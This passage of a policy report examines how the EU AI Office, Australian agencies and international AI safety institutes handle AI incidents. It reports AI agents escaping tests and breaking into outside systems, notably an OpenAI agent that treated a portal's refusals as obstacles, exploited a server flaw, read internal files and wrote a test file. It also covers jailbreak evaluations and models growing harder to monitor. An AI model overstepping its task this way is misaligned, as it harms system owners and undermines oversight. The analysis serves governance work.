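All these powers legally belong to the Commission, and the AI Office is only the part of it that does the work. A decision to withdraw an American model would therefore come from the institution that also negotiates trade with Washington. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, has asked the Commission to guarantee the Office's "operational independence", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

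### The first requests for information

The Commission used the mildest of its powers, requesting information from AI companies, within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

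The questions came in two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The total of "more than 30" in many news reports is therefore a poor measure of how many companies were asked about safety, since most of them may have received questions only about copyright and transparency.

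Lawyers also disagree about how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding in general. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was headed "Simple request for information", and in some EU procedures a company may leave a simple request unanswered. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so ignoring one would be a considerable risk for a developer.

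The companies replied, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

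Virkkunen said the Office had to ask because the Commission had no overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press, even though the companies had filed the reports the law requires. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to report doesn't help when a company hasn't noticed the incident.

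Some newspapers had called the requests an investigation. Virkkunen described a formal investigation as something the Commission could still open.

### Whether the law covers a failed test

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers therefore conclude the Commission has no jurisdiction. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament complain that the law leaves Europeans unprotected during testing.

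A Commission official gave journalists a narrower reading of the exemption. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but the Act would apply if the model got out and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this will lead to legal disputes.

The Commission can point out that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is certainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, which hardly describes an accident. The Commission may have a better argument about models that are already on sale. If an escaped agent runs on one of them, the developer already has to assess and reduce that model's risks, and the break-in is evidence of how well it has done so. The lawyers' objection is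 much stronger for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

### Where national security begins

The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2 of the AI Act repeats this limit and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the Polish army adapts a commercial model to choose targets, the AI Office has no authority over how the army uses it. The Office still supervises the developer of the ordinary version that Polish companies buy.

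The exclusion also limits what the Office can learn. It can demand test results from Anthropic but cannot make a national intelligence service reveal which attacks hostile states already carry out. A separate treaty article lets any government withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The EU's diplomatic service has an intelligence analysis centre, INTCEN, but it relies largely on what national services choose to send it.

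If the Office's testers found that a model could break into software used by power companies, several other bodies would have a use for the result.

| Possible recipient | Likely route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's cyber-security unit | Directly, since it is in the same department as the AI Office | Trade secrets must stay confidential |
| ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency | Through that unit, which it supports | ENISA has no power over AI developers |
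| National AI authorities | Contacts under the AI Act, including the AI Board | Many supervise products and have no cyber specialists |
| National cyber agencies | Through ENISA and the EU's network of incident-response teams | They may not pass on what they know in return |
| National intelligence services | Through their own country's cyber agency | The AI Act gives them no role |

The last two steps are short in France, where the cyber agency is part of the prime minister's security secretariat. The same finding could take much longer to arrive in a country where these bodies are more separate.

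A biological finding would be harder to pass on, because the EU has no equivalent of ENISA for biological weapons. The Commission's health-emergency department, HERA, could prepare vaccines and medicines, but the defence laboratories that could assess the finding belong to the member states.

Confidentiality rules apply at every stage. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, but it does not stop them from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell power companies about the weakness in their software without revealing how the developer built the model. Classified information is more restricted, because the government that supplied it normally has to agree before anyone passes it on. If the Estonian intelligence service told ENISA that Russian hackers were using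 the same weakness, ENISA might be unable to tell the AI Office.

### The AI Board and the scientific panel

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities, but does not supervise companies. The Commission must consult it before evaluating a model. In September Commission officials planned a technical briefing for the Board on recent AI incidents, according to TRT Haber's *AB ülkeleri yapay zeka kurallarını görüşecek*. Representatives could then pass the information to their own ministries, although most of these ministries deal with digital or economic policy.

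Until now the country holding the EU's rotating presidency has chaired the Board. In November members endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair for two years, starting with the meeting expected in March. That should give the Board more continuity, since the presidency changes every six months.

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for two-year terms. Most are academics, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk. The panel advises on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

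The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules but is not subject to them. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission then informs the AI Board and may use its powers to investigate.

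The word "may" leaves the decision with the Commission, but an alert would still be awkward to ignore because independent scientists would have put a reasoned warning on file, and the member states' representatives would know about it. The American executive order gives no outside expert a comparable role.

Panel members have no automatic access to models, and they have signed confidentiality declarations. They can ask the Commission to demand information they need for their work. They are not known to have issued an alert so far, but they supplied questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

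### An incident in three countries

Suppose hospitals in Spain, Poland and Sweden use an AI agent to run their computer networks. One American company built both the agent and the model that powers it. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the agent locks staff out of patient records in all three countries.

The hospitals are the first to notice the incident. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cyber-security law, gives them 24 hours to warn their national cyber authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Because the incident crosses borders, those authorities also inform ENISA and the other affected countries.

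The developer has a separate duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves the company some room for judgement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cyber-security breach. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

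The national cyber agencies could therefore know about the attack days before the AI Office does. NIS2 predates the Office and gives it no role in incident reporting, so somebody at ENISA would have to realise that the hospitals' reports and the developer's report described the same attack.

A third duty will begin in December 2027 at the earliest, when the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems start to apply. Developers of those systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover Article 55, so a company with both duties will have to reconcile them itself.

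Once they know about the problem, the hospitals can switch off the agent, and the cyber agencies can warn other hospitals. The AI Office supervises both the agent and the model because the same company made them. It could ask for records, test the model and order a fix. If a different company had built the agent, national authorities would normally supervise the agent and the Office would supervise only the model. The three countries might then reach different conclusions about the same product.

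If the attacker worked for a foreign state, the national intelligence services would be responsible for finding him. They could share what they learned with each other without telling the Commission. The Office could then make the developer fix the weakness without learning who had exploited it or what else he had attacked.

Estonia and Finland evidently think the present arrangements are not enough. Before EU leaders met in Dublin in November, the two governments called for "EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents", according to Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin*.

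### Five months to obtain Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models were an early test of the EU's powers. UK AISI evaluated the first version before Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but the EU had to negotiate for access. In late May, after lobbying by the Commission, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. The two sides then had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. In June the American export controls complicated the talks.

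Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that access to models would become mandatory in August "where necessary", Agence Europe reported. But ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was confirmed only on 10 September, nearly six weeks after the Commission gained its powers and more than two months after Washington lifted its licence requirement. A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by then, according to *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (BDM, 2026).

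The threat of a formal order may have helped the talks progress, but there is no public evidence that the Commission issued one. An order might also have been the wrong tool. The Commission can demand access when checking a developer's compliance or investigating a systemic risk, but ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act, and much of a cyber agency's interest in Mythos is in finding weaknesses before attackers do.

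The agreement left out Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest version at the time. The law probably could not have changed that. If Anthropic offers a model only in the United States, the model is not on the EU market, so the Commission has no product to withdraw and little basis for a fine. American restrictions could be an obstacle even for a model on sale in Europe, as they could for Britain. An EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that the problem could arise again.

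### Legal power and the people to use it

In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AFP put the Office's total staff at around 125 in October, but it is unclear whether people had left or the two figures counted staff differently. UK AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the Office has safety staff. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also call on the panel's 60 part-time advisers, but they cannot replace a permanent team of engineers.

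Legal powers make up for some of this. The Office can make companies do work that a voluntary testing body would have to do itself, because developers of the most capable models must use outside evaluators and explain the results. But the Office still has to judge whether those explanations are right. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter to EU leaders, a group of non-profits and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

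The Office could hire more engineers if the Commission funded them, but hiring would not give it access to intelligence. A member state could lend it security-cleared analysts from its national cyber agency, as other governments do for their testing bodies, and the AI Act does not forbid this. But the analysts could share with the Office only what their own government allowed, and few governments have such people to spare.

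## Australia: how the breach of a Medicare portal was handled across agencies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that published statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Australia had no equivalent of the EU's duty to report AI incidents, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell Services Australia. The Australian AI Safety Institute found out nine days after that. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, so outsiders can follow much of the government's response day by day.

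### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the tabled documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Most reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

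When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that let it send instructions to the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

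Both OpenAI and the government said they had found no sign that the agent saw patient records. The defence minister, Richard Marles, gave a stronger reassurance when he said the portal contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

It is less clear whether the agent accessed credentials such as passwords. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence of this, but Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026) lists authentication data among the retrieved files. That report is second-hand and probably weaker evidence than the email, but the government has not published the full findings, which could settle the question.

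Investigators also looked at the websites of three other public bodies. Marles said the agent's activity there appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. This is hard to reconcile with the attempt to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, unless he meant only the information the agent actually obtained.

### From the breach to the announcement

| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
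|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's cyber team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
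| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 22 September | Officials hold a technical meeting with OpenAI | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it while checking billions of past agent runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

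OpenAI then waited another 29 days. It told reporters it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It also emailed a mailbox for public tips, although it had access to much more senior people. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. There is no evidence that Altman knew about the breach at the time.

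The other nine days passed within government. The cyber team checked the mailbox once a day and missed the email on the first day. It found the message on a Friday afternoon, began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, Services Australia then told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agency, which took over the technical investigation. The news took four more days to reach the coordinator, who brings agencies together after a serious cyber incident.

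It is unclear when the institute's parent ministry, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, found out about the breach, or whether anyone told the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Agencies must normally notify the regulator when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, so Services Australia had no duty to do so if the agent saw no personal information.

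OpenAI had offered a technical briefing in its first email, but officials did not fully understand what the agent had done until the meeting twelve days later, government services minister Katy Gallagher said in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI*. Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was at the United Nations to argue for international AI rules. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) pointed to the coincidence. The tabled messages suggest a more ordinary reason for the timing, since government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

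A legal duty to report would have helped most with the 29 days OpenAI took to disclose the breach after noticing it. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have brought the warning to Canberra by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier. The duty would not have helped with the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, or with delays at an agency that reads its security mailbox once a day.

### A young institute with an advisory role

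The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the institute would have A$30 million in funding to monitor harms from AI and advise on regulation, but no statutory powers. The national plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory controls on high-risk AI and relied on existing laws and regulators instead.

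The institute started work in early 2026 and was fully operational by July, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page by the independent MP Kate Chaney. It was only months old when the agent entered the portal. It tests and analyses new models, and since May it has had a cooperation agreement with UK AISI. The size of its staff is unclear, but its A$30 million in funding (about £15 million) could not support a large one. That is less than a quarter of what UK AISI has for a single year. After the breach, experts called for more funding and staff, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

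Nothing in the public record shows that the institute helped find the breach, receive OpenAI's warning or carry out the technical investigation. It did join the "rapid review" that the government commissioned in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister's department ran the review with the institute, ASD, the coordinator, Services Australia and the Office of AI.

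The Office of AI, which is newer still, mainly oversees the design of national AI standards. Albanese announced it in July 2026 and put it in his own department, as Matulionyte (2026) explained in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* Australia's AI testers are therefore in the industry department, its standards office in the prime minister's department, ASD in the defence portfolio, and the cyber coordinator in Home Affairs.

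In principle, existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator covers AI in medical devices, and the aviation regulator covers AI in aircraft. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said in July that the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator". This approach is weak because a general-purpose model does not belong to any one field. In 2025, Greg Sadler, the lead author of a study that consulted 64 experts, said they had found no one in charge of the broader risks (EIN Presswire, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, 2025).

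The national crisis framework has a similar gap because it assigns each type of hazard to a minister and a coordinating department but does not list AI. The closest type is a cyber incident, defined as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. The cyber security minister leads the response to cyber incidents and Home Affairs coordinates it, as Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* explains.

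The Medicare breach fits that definition well. The agent read non-public files, which affects confidentiality, and wrote one to the server, which affects integrity. The government therefore already had a process for this incident, and the delay was in getting the email into it.

### The hearing and the police

Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). By then OpenAI's security team knew about the breach, but the government did not. On 29 September the company published an apology and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to appear before the committee in Sydney, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

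Kwon apologised to the committee in person when it met on 6 October. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. If a law is coming anyway, they lose little by supporting it and may gain influence over the details. But their support also removes the argument that such a duty would be unworkable for developers.

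The Australian Federal Police told the committee in a written answer that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Yet in September Marles had said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ministers had asked a taskforce to look into it. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

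A prosecution might well have failed, because computer-crime offences usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and there is no sign that anybody at OpenAI told the agent to break in. But nobody reported the breach to the police, so this was never tested.

### What the government has promised

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations and published them, but it withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the review criticised Services Australia's mailbox, the four days after ASD learned of the breach, or neither. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place".

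News reports differed on how much had changed. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would require companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue". The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review created no new duty. Both accounts are right, because ministers promised more than the review recommended. They plan to introduce a bill in 2027, so reporting remains voluntary for now.

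The government also promised a new AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. Companies would have to control security at every stage of development, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and allow independent tests of their models. Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would carry out those tests (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The institute would remain a technical body, but the regulator could penalise a developer that refused it access.

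The rule on development would matter most for a case like this one because the agent was running in an internal test. Australia could write a law that covers such tests, which the EU's law largely exempts, but it would find it hard to inspect a test run on American computers.

The review also recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would avoid the problem of intent, but it could also discourage reporting, because a company that promptly describes its agent's break-in may be giving prosecutors evidence against it. Apparently to address this, the review also suggested legal protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled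 on existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell it about cyber attacks.

The plan will not work without people who can do the testing. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people?"

### A cyber incident or an AI incident

There is a good case for treating the Medicare breach as an ordinary cyber incident. A human intruder could have used the old portal's flaw in the same way. The remedy was also ordinary, since Services Australia closed the portal and began moving its data to a better-protected site. ASD has the investigators and the legal powers, and its annual threat report in October already listed unintended actions by AI agents among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. In May, a government advisory had treated frontier AI mainly as making existing weaknesses more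 urgent, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. A second reporting route could also cause delays if a company or agency had to decide which one to use.

Closing the portal did not fix the agent. Finding out whether it would do the same elsewhere requires studying its instructions, its records and the missing safeguards, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. A cyber team is trained to ask how an intruder got in and what they took, and may not ask why a research tool treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around, or whether the developer's other models do the same. The institute exists to answer such questions, but it was not told about the breach for nine days.

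Some AI incidents involve no intrusion. If a model gave someone useful help with a biological weapon, no computer system would lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the cyber plan would not apply. Open Forum therefore proposes giving AI incidents their own category in the crisis framework and their own response plan. The Medicare breach is weak evidence for that proposal because the cyber category covered it, but the cyber plan does leave some other AI incidents uncovered.

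The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Developers could send every report to ASD's cyber centre, which would pass a copy to the institute the same day. ASD would deal with the damaged system while the institute examined the model, and the institute would lead on incidents with no intrusion. This would need clear instructions more than a new organisation. According to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026), the November package includes guidance for agencies on when to escalate incidents, but it is not yet clear whether the guidance will require them to tell the institute.

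## Foreign counterparts: the international network, bilateral agreements and China

Most of the evidence about the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in OpenAI's records in the United States. Other national AI safety bodies face the same difficulty, because a model's developer, its victims and the people best able to test it may all be in different countries. Nine countries and the EU cooperate through an international network, and some of them have also signed bilateral agreements. China, whose developers are the closest rivals to American ones, is outside the network and talks to the US government through a separate channel.

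### A network without obligations

Governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) explains that Germany and Italy also signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU.

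The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The statement qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold all its results without breaking a commitment. Adan and colleagues, writing just before the launch, thought the network was better understood as a group of separate bodies than as a single body. It had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions.

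The United States was the first chair. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images used for fraud. The U.S. government promised $3.8 million of this through USAID, its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

### Three joint tests

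The network finished its first joint test, led by experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes, in time for the San Francisco meeting. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that they could share without a company's permission. They tested its academic knowledge and its abilities in several languages. They also tested it for "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes up something that is not in the text it is supposed to work from.

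The main lesson was that small differences in method changed the results, as did the techniques each team used to get the best out of the model. Suppose a model solves a certain task in one attempt out of five. A team that allows one attempt will record a success 20% of the time, while a team that allows ten and counts the best will record one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). A minister who compared the two scores might think one country had a much more dangerous model.

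The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the participants' later account, reports that they put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and a language model graded the answers.

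The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. A Kenyan ministry therefore cannot assume that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will refuse it in Kiswahili, and it cannot leave the checking to another model. These results are probably the best argument for a wide membership, because Britain and the United States would have struggled to produce them alone.

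In July 2025 the members turned to testing AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led tests on cyber security. They used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems with the testing methods, because agent testing was still too new for scores to mean much.

The published accounts of these exercises mention no unreleased models and no classified questions. That made the results easy to share but less useful to security agencies, which mostly want to know about the newest models and the most dangerous skills. The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not among the participants in the second and third.

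### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. The new name sounded more like that of a scientific society, and the network had become close to one.

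The United States is still a member of the network. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement and open questions from San Diego in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. NIST, the American standards agency, announced the same work in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which it probably would not have done if the United States had left.

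The next meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The network's first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out at the same time under the network's new initials, NAAIMES. It is for independent testers and covers how to choose a benchmark that fits a test's purpose, make scores comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document builds on NIST's guidance. The Americans therefore still influenced the network's methods a month after the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of particular models.

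Three members also published essays. Singapore's was about testing a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's aims and methods while withholding dangerous details, such as working jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons. The French institute, INESIA, advised testers with limited time to first identify the decision their work should inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. The public seldom learns who planned to use the results of the tests described so far, so few of those tests would pass INESIA's check.

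The members next plan to work on guidance for testing agents. The network has not published a way to warn its members about a dangerous model, and its guidance would not have helped Australia learn of the Medicare breach any sooner.

### London, Washington and Canberra

An agreement between two governments can cover more than one among ten. On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' AI safety institutes. The institutes would share information about the capabilities and risks of models, work on common methods and explore exchanges of staff. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

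That autumn, both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They published their findings together in November in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

They covered biology, cyber skills, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. In several of these fields each institute ran its own tests instead of repeating the other's:

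| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Public hacking challenges: 32.5% solved, against 35% for the best comparison model | Public and private challenges at "apprentice" level: 36%, against 29% |
| Software and AI development | Improving machine-learning models: a score of 57%, against 48% | Private software engineering tasks: 66%, against 64% |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks got past them in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely got past them |

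In cyber tests, the American institute found the model behind its best rival, while the British institute found it ahead. Both results can be right, because the institutes used different tasks and the American gap was only one challenge out of 40 (13 solved instead of 14). If only one institute had tested the model, its government would have received a simpler answer and might have trusted it too much.

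The two bodies tested OpenAI's o1 the next month, and they kept working together after both were renamed. In 2025 CAISI looked for security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent while UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI described both efforts that September. Dividing the work by subject saves time, but each government then relies on the other for results on the subjects it didn't test.

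Politics has made that reliance riskier. A technology agreement between the two governments in September 2025 included cooperation and staff exchanges between their institutes. Three months later the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the agreement over trade disputes. In 2026 the June export controls and the White House's later request to withhold new models affected British testers' access, and the memorandum gave the testers no right to object.

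The newest memorandum is between Britain and Australia. Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton, the ministers responsible for the two institutes, signed it in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will do research together, develop good practice for tests, and share what they learn about frontier models, including the models' use in cyberattacks and in defence. The agreement also "opens the door" to staff exchanges, but that wording doesn't commit either institute to them.

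The OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal 25 days after the ministers signed. A small new institute could use help from a large one in a case like this, but neither government has said whether the Australians asked for it. They could not have asked before 19 September, when their institute learned of the breach.

As the governments described them, neither memorandum transfers access to models. A developer gives UK AISI access to a model under an agreement between the two, which gives Australian testers no rights. UK AISI can tell the Australians how it tested the model and perhaps what it found, but they must negotiate with the developer themselves if they want to check those findings. Classified findings are normally shared separately, under older agreements between intelligence services.

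### What a body can sign and share

The network's members differ in what they have to offer and in who must approve what they share.

| Type of body | Example | What it can share most easily | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre in a standards agency | CAISSI | Test methods and technical guidance | Other agencies own the classified findings |
| Institute in a ministry | UK AISI | Methods, staff and some results | Developers expect confidentiality |
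| Group led by a security secretariat | INESIA | Methods; warnings through its cyber agency | No legal identity of its own |
| Office under a council of ministries | J-AISI | Guidelines and testing tools | Members have different rules on information |
| Regulator | EU AI Office | Its approach to risk and enforcement | Strict confidentiality rules |

Ministers signed both of the memoranda above, which helps because they can commit their departments. But Raimondo could not promise Britain anything that belonged to the NSA. A British tester who wanted the American intelligence behind a cyber benchmark would probably have to go through GCHQ, which has shared intelligence with the NSA for decades. France has a similar channel in ANSSI, which could warn foreign cyber agencies without going through INESIA.

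The European AI Office can compel companies to provide the most information, but it may have the least freedom to share it. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so a lawyer could argue that they do not qualify. British testers might therefore be unable to see OpenAI's confidential answers to the Commission about the company's escaped agents unless OpenAI agreed or British and EU officials found another legal route.

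If UK AISI sent its unpublished results to the EU, they could become evidence in a case for fining the developer, and the developer might share less with the institute in future.

### Proposals for tiers and sharing rules

Adan and colleagues wanted the network to have three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to all shared material. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who could join working groups and see some material but not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could be observers on particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating places for other core members.

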